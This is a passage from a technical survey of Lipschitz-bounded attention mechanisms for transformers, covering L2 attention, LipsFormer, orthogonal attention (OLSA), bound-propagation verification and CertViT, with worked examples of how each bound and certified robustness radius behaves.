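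For the Euclidean norm, the slopes they found also seemed to grow like log N, without the factor √N. They could not tell whether the bound is loose or the search, which was harder in this norm, had failed. There is some reason to suspect that the bound is loose. In dot-product attention, the factor √N arises when many tokens attend to the same one. With tied L2 attention, tokens close enough to attend strongly to one token tend to be close to each other, so they share much of their weight among themselves. If the factor √N could be removed, the bound of 75 would shrink to a few units at N = 1,024. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still gives the original rates.

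Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, derived a bound at about the same time by a different route. They treat a sequence as a cloud of points and measure how far, on average, the points of one cloud must move to produce another, adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance. For the score −‖x_i − x_j‖², without weight matrices, their bound is

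2D · ( 0.86 · √D · √(ln N + 0.18) + √D + 3 ),

where D is the width of a token. It grows only like √(log N), but the factors of D make it large. For 64-dimensional tokens it is about 3,750 at N = 1,024 and about 4,700 at a million tokens. Kim and colleagues summarise its growth as √(D log N), which leaves out the factor D in front. In a 2021 version of the work, Vuckovic and colleagues suspect that an extra factor of √D, which comes from adding up absolute changes, is avoidable.

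Vuckovic and colleagues' approach can compare sequences of different lengths, so it covers removing or inserting a word, which a bound based on the Jacobian cannot do directly. They also point out that smoothness can be a disadvantage. Earlier researchers had found that language models completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that one added word may change the model's internal vectors too little, though they did not test this.

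### Invertible attention

Kim and colleagues used their bound to build an invertible residual block. If f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the output y = x + f(x) determines x, and repeating the step x ← y − f(x) recovers it. With a constant of 0.5, each step at least halves the error, so 20 steps reduce it by a factor of at least a million. Some generative models need such blocks to compute exact probabilities.

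They first tried this with randomly initialised attention of eight heads, multiplied by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, on sequences of 64 tokens with one token set to zero. The step recovered the inputs for L2 attention when the multiplier was small enough, but failed for dot-product attention with either random or trained weights. These tests cover only the sampled inputs, so to guarantee invertibility everywhere, they divide L2 attention by its infinity-norm bound, which they found tighter than the Euclidean one, and call this version contractive.

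### The character-level language model

The division makes attention much weaker, so Kim and colleagues tested its effect on language modelling. They trained transformers with eight heads and 512-dimensional tokens to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, using sentences of up to 288 characters. They measured performance by negative log-likelihood, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct character. Lower values are better.

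With a carefully tuned learning rate, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices did about as well as dot-product attention. Tying the matrices made the results slightly worse. Doubling the width of the shared matrix, which restores the number of parameters, did not help, so the drop in performance seems to come from the tying, not the smaller number of parameters. The limit on how much weight a token can give to others may be part of the reason. The contractive version did worse at equal depth but caught up with more layers.

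They then repeated the training with a fixed learning rate:

| Layers | Dot-product | L2, tied | L2, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed to train | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The best contractive model, with 16 layers, came within 0.012 of the score of the best dot-product model, which had eight. Tied L2 attention achieved the best score, at 12 layers. Both L2 versions trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that fitted on one GPU. Kim and colleagues link this stability to the range of the outputs. On sequences with one zero token, a trained L2 layer's outputs spread about as widely as its inputs, while a dot-product layer's outputs spread much more widely.

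These results suggest that bounding attention need not hurt performance much on a small task if the model can have more layers. They are weak evidence about certified language models, because only the attention step had a bound and Kim and colleagues did not measure robustness. The scores are the best test results reached during training, so they slightly overstate how well all the models would do on fresh text.

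### Later uses

Several later projects adopted L2 attention for stability. *ViTGAN* (2021) used it in a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Lipschitz limits on the discriminator help keep training stable. L2 attention with tied matrices made training more stable, but adding standard spectral normalisation slowed it badly. *LesionAid* (2023) used L2 attention in a network that generates images of skin lesions and also reports better stability, but its printed formula omits the extra matrix A, without which the proof of Kim and colleagues does not apply.

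*A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) models tokens moving through the layers as a continuous flow, and L2 attention is one of the variants it analyses. Certified vision models have also used L2 attention, and its Lipschitz bound is part of their robustness certificate.

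## LipsFormer, which compares tokens by cosine similarity

A small change in the input to dot-product attention can change its output a lot, partly because its scores grow with the size of the tokens. L2 attention avoids this by scoring each pair of tokens by the distance between them. Another approach keeps the dot product but divides it by the vectors' lengths, so the scores stay in a fixed range however large the tokens are.

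### Dividing the scores by the size of the inputs

In *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) divide all the scores of a head by a single number, the largest of the products uv, uw and vw. Here u is the Euclidean length of all the queries taken together, v is the length of the longest key and w is the length of the longest value. The divisor depends on w because a shift in the attention weights moves the output further when the values are long.

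LipsFormer's bound on the Lipschitz constant of a transformer head is e^√3 + 2√6, or about 10.6, in the Euclidean norm. It holds for tokens of any size and does not grow with the number of tokens N, whereas the Euclidean bound for L2 attention grows with √N.

But the head loses most of its ability to pick out particular tokens. If n queries all have the same length, u is √n times that length, so no score can exceed 1/√n. With 196 tokens, the scores lie between −0.071 and 0.071, and each token's largest attention weight is at most about 15% above its smallest, so the head returns nearly the plain average of the values.

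This matters less in graph networks, where each item attends only to its neighbours and often has few of them. Dasoulas and colleagues developed the method to train deeper graph networks. The division kept gradients stable in a 20-layer network, where they otherwise grew to about 10⁸ during training. On Cora, a collection of research papers linked by citations, it raised the accuracy of a 30-layer network from 29.5% to 69.3%. An ordinary two-layer network reaches about 82% on the same data, so the extra depth did not help there. Extra depth helped when the researchers deleted the features of all unlabelled papers, because information then has to travel further through the graph.

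### Scaled cosine attention

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, divide each vector by its own length instead of dividing all the scores by one number. Their head computes queries, keys and values as usual and then replaces each query q by

q / √(‖q‖² + ε),

and does the same for each key and value. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero. Apart from its effect, every vector now has length 1, and the dot product of a query and a key is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The output is

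ν · softmax(τ Q Kᵀ) · V,

where Q, K and V hold the rescaled vectors, and ν and τ are fixed or learned numbers.

The scores no longer depend on the vectors' lengths, so the factor τ determines how selective the head can be. Qi and colleagues use 12, so the scores range from −12 to 12, and a key pointing in the query's direction gets about 163,000 times the weight of a perpendicular one. With 1,024 tokens, one aligned key gets over 99% of the weight if all the others are perpendicular.

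The query and key matrices can differ, so a token can give most of its weight to another token, which tied L2 attention does not allow. Swin Transformer V2, an image model, also uses cosine scores but leaves the values at their full length. Qi and colleagues point out that its attention has no Lipschitz bound, since a small shift in the weights can move the output arbitrarily far when the values are long enough.

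### Why normalisation is steep near zero

Dividing a vector by its length keeps only its direction, and a tiny move can completely change the direction of a very short vector. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart. After division they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, a thousand times as far. With vectors ten times shorter the factor is 10,000, so without ε the slope has no limit. This applies to any query-key normalisation, which developers of large models use to stop attention scores from growing during training.

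With ε in the formula, the slope is greatest at zero, where it equals 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. With that ε, the two vectors in the example become (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71), which are still 707 times as far apart as before.

LayerNorm has the same weakness because it divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries. It turns (5.001, 4.999) into (1, −1) and (4.999, 5.001) into (−1, 1), so inputs 0.0028 apart become outputs 2.83 apart. Qi and colleagues show that the slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Their formula has no ε, unlike the version for which Kim and colleagues proved a finite Lipschitz constant.

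LipsFormer uses CenterNorm instead, which still subtracts the average of the entries but drops the division. It multiplies the centred token by D/(D − 1), where D is the token's width, and then applies a learned factor and offset to each entry. Before training, its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), or 1.016 for D = 64, which Qi and colleagues round to 1. Their smallest CSwin-based model has 50 CenterNorm steps, whose constants multiply to about 1.26. This factor hardly matters for training, but a certificate would have to include it.

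Unlike LayerNorm, CenterNorm does not limit the length of a token. With dot-product attention, tokens could therefore grow without limit and make the attention steeper. CenterNorm needs an attention rule whose Lipschitz bound holds for tokens of any length.

### The attention bound

For one head and N tokens, the Euclidean bound of Qi and colleagues is

K ≤ (ν/√ε) · ( 2N(N − 1) · τ · ‖W_K‖ + 2(N − 1) · τ · ‖W_Q‖ + 2N · ‖W_V‖ ),

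with spectral norms of the key, query and value matrices. They divide the joined output of several heads by the number of heads, so the largest bound for a single head also covers the whole layer.

The table evaluates the formula for N = 128, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and matrices of norm 1.

| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Keys | 390,144,000 |
| Queries | 3,048,000 |
| Values | 256,000 |
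| Total | 393,448,000 |

The LipsFormer bound is about 3.9 × 10⁸ for one layer, and the keys account for 99% of it. With the same norms and number of tokens, the L2 bound of Kim and colleagues is about 17 for a 64-dimensional head. The LipsFormer bound grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, N, so at 1,024 tokens it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰.

The proof has a gap because it bounds the change in one token's output but presents the result as a bound on the Euclidean change in all N outputs together. The formula is still a valid bound, since a more direct argument gives a smaller one. If ν = 1, the matrices have norm 1 and the input moves by a distance d, then the queries, keys and values each move by at most d/√ε.

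- If a query moves by some distance, each of its scores changes by at most τ times that distance, since the keys have length at most 1. If no score of a token changes by more than h, its output moves by at most h, since the values also have length at most 1. The queries therefore contribute at most τ/√ε to the bound.
- A key appears in the scores of all N tokens. Each of the N outputs can move by up to τ · d/√ε, and together they have a Euclidean length of √N times that, so the keys contribute √N · τ/√ε.
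- The values also reach all N outputs, but without the factor τ, so they contribute √N/√ε.

The sum is

(τ + √N · τ + √N) / √ε,

which is about 159,000 for the numbers above, roughly 2,500 times smaller than the published bound. The keys still dominate, with about 85% of the total, because a query affects only one output and a key affects all of them.

No valid bound can be small at these settings, because the attention step is steep at some inputs. For the one-dimensional tokens 0, t and −t, the first token's entry in the Jacobian is (2τ + 1)/(3√ε), or 8,333, for every t much larger than 0.001. The entry stops growing with t under cosine attention, but dot-product attention reaches the same value only when t is above 100. With one token at zero and 127 others split almost evenly between t and −t, the entry is about 11,900. Even if that were the exact Lipschitz constant of an entire network,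 a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.0006, less than a sixth of one grey level in one colour value.

A larger ε lowers the bound, to about 159 at ε = 1. But vectors much shorter than 1 then stay short, and the scores are no longer true cosines. Training can also undo this reduction, because multiplying the query matrix by 1,000 has the same effect on the queries as dividing ε by a million. The slope depends on the size of the weight matrices relative to √ε, so a large ε helps only if something also keeps the weights small.

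### Residual connections, initialisation and DropPath

LipsFormer replaces the usual residual sum x + f(x) with x + α · f(x), where α is a learned vector with one small number for each entry of the token. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the sum has a Lipschitz bound of 1 plus the largest entry of α. With 24 connections and α = 1/24, these bounds multiply to (1 + 1/24)²⁴, or about 2.7, compared with 16.8 million for the ordinary sum.

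Qi and colleagues prove more generally that a network with M such connections and α = 1/M has a bound of e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any f. The bound therefore no longer grows with depth alone. However, for κ = 3.9 × 10⁸, e^κ has about 170 million digits. Multiplying the blocks' bounds one by one gives a smaller bound, but it is still about 10⁸⁷ for twelve attention steps with a bound of 3.9 × 10⁸ and twelve feed-forward steps with a bound of 1.

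Spectral initialisation divides each convolution and feed-forward matrix by its spectral norm once, before training, so that each matrix starts with spectral norm 1. These norms can change during training.

DropPath skips each residual branch at random with probability p during training. A skipped block passes its input on unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so Qi and colleagues argue that DropPath lowers the network's bound. Newhouse and colleagues found that the released code also multiplies every branch it keeps by 1/(1 − p). If a branch has bound L, its block's bound is then 1 with probability p and 1 + αL/(1 − p) otherwise. The average is 1 + αL, the same as without DropPath. DropPath is also off when a trained model makes predictions, so it cannot improve a certificate.

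### Results on ImageNet

Qi and colleagues built LipsFormer versions of Swin and CSwin, two vision transformers that compute attention within limited areas of an image. They trained the models for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Base design | Original: parameters | Original: accuracy | LipsFormer: parameters | LipsFormer: accuracy |
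|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, tiny | 29M | 81.3% | 31M | 82.7% |
| Swin, small | 50M | 83.0% | 54M | 83.5% |
| Swin, base | 88M | 83.5% | 96M | 84.0% |
| CSwin, tiny | 23M | 82.7% | 24M | 83.5% |
| CSwin, small | 35M | 83.6% | 38M | 83.8% |
| CSwin, base | 78M | 84.2% | 83M | 84.6% |

The CSwin versions had the highest accuracy in their size classes in the 2023 comparison. A Swin version with 214 million parameters reached 83.5%, less than the 96-million-parameter version, although it fitted the training images better.

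All the LipsFormer models trained without learning-rate warmup, the practice of starting with very small training steps and enlarging them over the first epochs. Transformers often fail to train without it. To find out which parts mattered, Qi and colleagues changed one part at a time in the tiny CSwin version and trained each variant for 100 epochs, using warmup only in the run that tested it.

| Change | Accuracy |
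|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Five epochs of warmup | 81.2% |
| LayerNorm instead of CenterNorm | did not converge |
| No normalisation | 80.3% |
| Dot-product attention | diverged |
| L2 attention | 81.3% |
| α starting at 0.4 instead of 0.2 | diverged |
| Xavier initialisation instead of spectral | 81.6% |
| No DropPath | 81.3% |
| No added convolutions | 80.7% |

The runs with LayerNorm and dot-product attention are good evidence that replacing them lets the model train without warmup, at least at this size. The evidence that the replacements improve accuracy is weaker. LipsFormer also adds convolutions to every block, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, which is about the tiny model's lead over CSwin. Xavier initialisation, a common method that does not set spectral norms to 1, did just as well as spectral initialisation. Differences of 0.3 points may also be due to chance,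 since the table has one result for each variant.

### Stable training and certified robustness

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to make training stable. They assume that a network trains stably if small changes to its inputs or weights change its output only a little, and they address the part about inputs. They report no certified radii and no tests against adversarial examples. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of test photographs, the base CSwin version of LipsFormer reached 74.5%, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary Swin-B. This is evidence that the models generalise to new photographs, but it does not show how they respond to deliberate alterations.

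Several steps in LipsFormer's analysis are reasonable for stabilizing training but would invalidate a certificate. The analysis rounds the constant of CenterNorm, and its main argument treats the activation function GELU as 1-Lipschitz, although the appendix gives about 1.10 and the true value is 1.129. A training method can tolerate such errors because a network does not become unstable when its bound is 13% higher than expected. Unlike a certificate, it can also tolerate a very steep slope at inputs that never occur.

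Later that year, three of the same researchers published *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (Qi, Wang and Zhang, 2023), which again treats Lipschitz constants as a way to prevent exploding gradients. The paper lists why warmup matters so much, especially in large models, among its open questions.

Newhouse and colleagues raise two objections to LipsFormer's Lipschitz bound. The first is that the official code sets ε to 0, which they say may make a finite bound impossible. The three-token example supports this, since its slope of (2τ + 1)/(3√ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. Unless the code protects against short vectors in some other way, its attention step has no global bound. This need not have affected the ImageNet results, because training can go well as long as queries, keys and values rarely come close to zero. The problem is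 also easy to fix with a positive ε, and Newhouse and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁶ in their own version.

Their second objection is that LipsFormer limits the weights only at initialisation. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies to the early stages of training. With a positive ε, a trained LipsFormer still has a finite bound that can be computed from the final weights, but it can't be chosen in advance and nothing keeps it small. Newhouse and colleagues trained a LipsFormer on internet text, and its bound came to about 10¹³⁰. They set N in the attention formula to 128, the width of a head, although N counts tokens, so the bound for longer sequences would be even higher.

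Qi and colleagues suggest that limiting certain scaling parameters, such as α, would preserve the bound throughout training. That would not be enough, because the attention bound also depends on the norms of the query, key and value matrices, and the feed-forward matrices add their own factors. A developer would also have to limit the norms of all these matrices at every training step.

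## Orthogonal attention for certified text classifiers

Many of LipsFormer's matrices start with a spectral norm of 1 but can drift from it during training. A linear layer that stays orthogonal keeps a spectral norm of 1. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) applies this idea to text classifiers. Its method, One-Lipschitz Self-Attention (OLSA), makes every linear map in attention orthogonal and bounds the softmax part separately.

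### Earlier penalties on non-orthogonal matrices

Earlier work on transformers encouraged orthogonality without enforcing it. *On Orthogonality Constraints for Transformers* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. The penalty applies to the linear maps in the attention and feed-forward layers, but with λ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ it only weakly encourages orthogonality.

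It raised the bigger model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 28.4 to 29.6 on a large English–German benchmark. On six smaller translation tasks, the best variant gained between 1.0% and 7.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also penalise the matrix of attention weights when it is not orthogonal. Each row of weights is non-negative and sums to 1, so its squares can sum to 1, as orthogonality requires, only if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In an exactly orthogonal matrix, every token would therefore attend to exactly one token, and no two tokens to the same one. Such a small λ presumably keeps training far from this extreme.

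None of this gives a certificate. Zhang and colleagues do prove that a token's attention weights change by at most 2‖K‖/√d times the change in its query, where K holds the keys of the current input and d is the length of each key. But ‖K‖ grows with the tokens, and the result assumes the keys stay fixed.

*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) has a similar name to OLSA but a different purpose. It computes an orthogonal matrix of attention weights from the queries and keys, to make transformers without residual connections or normalisation easier to train. Multiplying by this matrix preserves the Euclidean length of the whole sequence but does not bound the slope, because the weights depend on the tokens. With two tokens, for example, the matrix is a rotation. If its angle comes from products of queries and keys, the angle changes faster for tokens with larger norms, and a given change of angle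 also moves those tokens further.

### How OLSA bounds attention

There are several ways to obtain an orthogonal matrix from freely trained numbers, and Luo and colleagues review the main ones. The Cayley transform starts from a matrix B that changes sign when flipped across its diagonal, and computes (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹. If B is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and −2 off the diagonal, the result is a quarter turn. Björck's method instead repeats the step

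W ← W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A head's query matrix usually has fewer output than input dimensions, so it cannot preserve every length, but it can drop some directions and preserve lengths in the others. Its Lipschitz constant is then still 1.

This takes care of the linear maps. To see what remains, let p_j be the weight a token gives to token j, v_j that token's value and o the weighted average. If the input changes slightly, so that each value changes by Δv_j and each score by Δs_j, the output changes by approximately

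Σ p_j · ( Δv_j + Δs_j · (v_j − o) ).

This is a weighted sum over the elements of the softmax, and OLSA bounds attention with a similar sum. With orthogonal maps, Δv_j is never longer than the change in token j. The other term multiplies the change in a score by the distance between a value and the average, and orthogonality limits neither factor.

The head in the example with tokens 0, t and −t is orthogonal, because all its weights are 1, yet its slope grows without limit. The theorem of Kim and colleagues therefore still applies to heads with orthogonal maps. OLSA's Lipschitz constant also requires a different score, a limit on the size of the tokens, or a bound that holds only near a given input.

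*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) lists OLSA beside L2 attention among designs that replace dot-product attention with a Lipschitz-controlled variant. This suggests that OLSA uses a different score, although one line in a related-work survey is weak evidence. A limit on token size would also be natural, because a text classifier's inputs come from a finite vocabulary. No token vector entering the first layer can be longer than the longest word vector plus the radius to be certified.

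The work was submitted to ICLR 2023. The paper index AMiner lists it under that conference, but this does not show that reviewers accepted it, so its results are best treated as those of a preprint. Xu's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Enhancing the robustness of machine learning models*, also presents a Lipschitz-constrained transformer, probably the same one.

### Certified radii on three tasks

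Yelp contains customer reviews, and SST contains sentences from film reviews. Both test whether a model recognises the writer's sentiment. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model decides whether the two mean the same thing.

| Task | Model | OLSA's certified radius | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 3 layers | 1.733 | 0.061 |
| SST | 3 layers | 0.979 | 0.110 |
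| QQP | OLSA on top of BERT | 0.368 | 0.071 |

OLSA's certified radius is about 28 times larger on Yelp, 9 times on SST and 5 times on QQP. This is probably both because training under a Lipschitz limit makes a network's output change more slowly with its input and because certificates for ordinary transformers underestimate their robustness. The ratios do not show how much each effect contributes. OLSA's certificate also takes much less computation than the earlier ones. If the whole classifier is 1-Lipschitz, a radius of 1.733 corresponds to a margin of about 2.45.

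A stable classifier can still be wrong, so the radii would be real progress if OLSA's clean accuracy is close to the ordinary transformer's, but much less progress if it is several points lower.

### What a radius around word vectors covers

A text transformer looks up each token's vector, or embedding, in a table. OLSA's certificate for Yelp and SST covers every change to these vectors whose total Euclidean length is below the certified radius. Most of these changes don't produce a sentence, because almost no point between two word vectors is itself a word's vector. The certificate covers a word swap only if the new word's vector lies close enough to the old one.

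Suppose "film" has the vector (0.9, 0.3) and "movie" has (0.6, 0.7). The distance between them is 0.5, so a certified radius of 0.979 or 1.733 covers the swap, but a radius of 0.061 or 0.110 does not. For several swaps, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. If the same sentence also replaces "great" with "superb", at a distance of 1.2, the total is 1.3, which 1.733 covers but 0.979 does not. Another swap at a distance of 1.2 raises the total to 1.77, which neither radius covers, so the classifier's answer may still be correct but is not certified.

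This makes it easy to check many sentences together. The check finds the distance from each word to its furthest permitted synonym and combines these distances in the same way. If eight words in a review have five synonyms each, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, versions of the review. If no synonym is more than 0.5 away, the total distance is at most 1.41, so a radius of 1.733 covers all of them with a single run of the model.

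The radius is meaningful only relative to the distances between word vectors in the embedding table. Multiplying all word vectors by ten and dividing the first layer's input by ten gives the same classifier with a radius ten times as large, but the distances between synonyms also grow tenfold. A radius of 1.733 in one table therefore cannot be compared with 0.5 in another, and determining how many word swaps either certificate covers requires measuring the distances between the words.

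A larger certified radius is not always better. Word vectors learned from the contexts in which words appear often place opposites near each other, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. If the vectors for these two words are a distance of 1 apart and "a good film" has a certified radius of 1.2, the classifier must give "a bad film" the same label. To be accurate at large radii, a sentiment classifier therefore needs an embedding table that places such words far apart.

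The same distance between two sentences can matter for one task and be harmless for another. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad". The swap changes the sentiment but not the sentence structure, so a sentiment classifier should react to it, but a classifier of sentence structure should ignore it. They conclude that no single distance between sentences can suit every task.

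Adding or removing a word is a different problem because it shifts the words after it. Inserting "not" as the third word of a 20-word review moves the 18 words after it by one place, so nearly every vector changes. The new sequence also has one more vector, so the Euclidean distance between the two is undefined without a rule for padding the shorter one. Replacing a word with a rare synonym causes the same problem when the model splits the synonym into several pieces.

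The QQP result needs more care because OLSA is only the classifier on top of BERT, a large pre-trained language model. The certified ball surrounds the vectors that BERT outputs. BERT itself uses ordinary attention and has no useful Lipschitz bound, so replacing one word with a synonym can move all of those vectors by an unknown amount. Running BERT on the changed text would show how far they moved, but it would then be just as easy to run the classifier and check its answer directly.

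### Propagating bounds through an ordinary transformer

One can also keep the ordinary transformer and bound its output over all inputs in a region. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first algorithm that does this for transformers.

The simplest version tracks a range for every number in the network. It loses the connections between numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, the ranges for x − x give −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. Shi and colleagues get much tighter results by bounding each number from above and below with linear functions, in which such terms cancel. The steps are:

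1. Choose a radius around the word vectors. This is the input region.
2. Carry the linear functions through each linear layer, which adds no error.
3. At each nonlinear operation, work out the range of its inputs and place one flat surface above the true function and one below it over that range.
4. At the output, calculate the lowest possible value of the correct class's score minus each rival's. If all are positive, the region is safe.
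5. Repeat with larger or smaller radii to find the largest one that passes.

Attention makes the third step hard because it multiplies quantities that both vary, first queries with keys and then weights with values. If x is at least a and y is at least b, the plane bx + ay − ab is a lower bound on the product xy, and it is too low by exactly (x − a)(y − b). This error can reach 0.01 if x and y each have a range of width 0.1, and 0.04 if the ranges are twice as wide. With the wider ranges, a score that sums 64 products can be off by up to 2.56, which is enough to change the ratio of two softmax weights by a factor of about 13.

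These errors widen the ranges that enter the next layer, where the surfaces fit worse, so certified radii shrink with depth even when the network itself stays robust. Computation also grows with text length. With 20 tokens and keys of length 64, one head multiplies 25,600 pairs of query and key entries, and with 200 tokens it multiplies 2.56 million. If the algorithm traces every range back to the input to keep it tight, the work also grows with the square of the number of layers. The algorithm must repeat all of this for every text.

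*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the region by a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by an unknown number within fixed limits. The method keeps track of which quantities depend on the same unknown as they pass through the layers. It certified larger radii than earlier methods, and it certified long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. For synonyms, the region can be the smallest box that contains the permitted vectors, which includes less unneeded space than a ball with the same radius in every direction. Later methods that bound softmax as a whole have increased the radii certified by Shi and colleagues' approach by up to 3.24 times, with similar running times.

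Bound propagation has a clear advantage over OLSA because it works on models that have already been trained. It covers only a region around one text, so it can also certify small radii for a shallow network whose global Lipschitz bound is infinite. Shi and colleagues found that their bounds reflect how important each word is for the predicted sentiment, which a single global constant cannot show. The errors in bound propagation add up in deeper networks, where OLSA's reported advantage is largest.

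### Text transformers in 2025 and 2026

The conference tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) still lists the "Lipschitzness Gap in Transformers" as an open problem.

Researchers have made some progress on edits that change a text's length. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) verifies transformers against sets of edits that the user specifies, including edits of this kind. For a fixed query, attention is a ratio of two running totals, and a recurrent network can update them one token at a time, which makes the effect of an inserted word easier to follow. The equivalence covers only a single layer, and models in use are much deeper. The edit-counting method that Brau and colleagues describe also covers insertions and deletions, but for convolutional classifiers.

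For large models, the practical option is randomized smoothing. The model classifies many copies of a text with words masked or replaced at random, and the most common label becomes the prediction. This works for any architecture, and the guarantee can cover a number of changed words instead of a distance between vectors. However, it requires many runs of the model. Recent variants need fewer because they first delete words that matter little to the meaning, so their guarantee applies to the shortened text.

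Sun and colleagues object that modified attention adds significant computation, and suggest replacing the worst case with an average. They take the change in a model's loss between two texts, divide it by the distance between the texts in one of the model's hidden layers, and average over the data. A low average gives a probabilistic guarantee for changes in that layer, without requiring a distance between sentences. But atypical texts hardly affect the average, and an attacker can choose one.

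A residual connection doubles the Lipschitz bound even around a 1-Lipschitz layer. Furuya and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the attention output. Their block computes x − η · a(x), where a(x) is the weighted average of the vectors Ay over all tokens y, and A is a learned matrix that also determines the attention scores. In one dimension, the slope of a(x) is a variance, so it lies between 0 and S, the largest squared length of any Ay. The slope of the whole block then lies between 1 − ηS and 1, so the block is 1-Lipschitz in x whenever η is at most 2/S.

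They prove that networks of such blocks can approximate any single-valued function that obeys the same kind of limits, for inputs in a bounded region. The drawback is again weak attention. If tokens have length up to R, the block can move a token of length R by at most 2/(‖A‖R²) of its length. Castin and colleagues measured ‖A‖R² at roughly 100 to 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2, and at those values the limit is between 2% and 0.2%.

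The constant of 1 also applies only when one token moves and the tokens it attends to stay fixed. Swapping a word changes what every other token attends to, so a certificate for text needs a second constant to bound that effect. Furuya and colleagues prove that this constant is finite, but it depends on the input region and the number of layers.

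## CertViT and other ways to lower the bound of existing vision transformers

Training a large vision transformer is expensive, so developers usually adapt one already trained on a large image collection. In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) tried to make such models certifiable by lowering their Lipschitz bound while preserving their accuracy. SpecFormer (2024) and JaSMin (2025) add a penalty to the training loss that is meant to make a model less sensitive to input changes, but they keep dot-product attention and provide no robustness certificates.

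### The proximal step and the projection step

Pre-trained vision transformers use dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz bound. Gupta and Verma therefore replace it with L2 attention, in which queries and keys share one matrix. They freeze the rest of the encoder and train the new attention layers for 40 to 70 epochs. The small model ViT-S/16 shrinks from 22.0 to 20.2 million parameters, which is consistent with removing its twelve 384 × 384 key matrices. Across 14 ImageNet models, the replacement lowers clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.7 points, but the smallest resulting bound is still about 2 × 10²⁷.

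For each layer separately, CertViT then looks for a weight matrix that nearly reproduces the layer's original outputs and has the smallest sum of absolute values of its entries. The spectral norm never exceeds this sum but can be far smaller. For the 192 × 192 identity matrix, the sum is 192 and the spectral norm is 1. Shrinking the sum therefore lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant only indirectly.

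The search uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a standard way to minimise a quantity under a constraint. It keeps a working copy Ŵ of the matrix and repeats:

1. Proximal step: W = sign(Ŵ) · max(|Ŵ| − β, 0). Every entry moves towards zero by β, and entries smaller than β become zero.
2. Projection step: W̃ = proj_C(2W − Ŵ). This is the matrix closest to 2W − Ŵ within the set C of matrices that preserve the layer's behaviour.
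3. Update: Ŵ ← Ŵ + λ · (W̃ − W), where λ is a step size.

A matrix W belongs to C if every batch of T training examples satisfies

Σ dist²(W x − y, ∂f(y)) ≤ T · η.

Here x is an input to the layer, y is the pre-trained layer's output for it, and η is the permitted error. The set ∂f(y) depends on the nonlinear function after the layer. If there is none, the distance is the length of Wx − y. With ReLU, an output that was positive must stay close to its old value, but where the output was zero, the number entering ReLU only has to be zero or negative. No formula exists for the projection onto C, so the algorithm goes through the batches and uses the gradient of each violated constraint to move the matrix back towards C.

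Suppose a layer is a single weight of 1, C allows any value from 0.8 to 1.2, β is 0.1 and λ is 1. The proximal step gives 0.9. The projection step starts from 2 · 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which C allows, and the update sets Ŵ to 0.9. In the next round, the proximal step gives 0.8, and the projection step starts from 2 · 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.7 and raises it to 0.8. Ŵ then stays at 0.9, and the algorithm has converged to a weight of 0.8, the smallest that C allows.

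Gupta and Verma print the update with W − W̃ instead of W̃ − W, which in this example would make the weight grow. They also print the proximal step without the maximum, so with β = 0.1 an entry of 0.05 would become −0.05. Both are presumably misprints. More seriously, their theory covers only nonlinear functions that never decrease and never have a slope above 1. GELU, which these transformers use, violates both conditions, so the convergence proof does not apply to layers followed by it.

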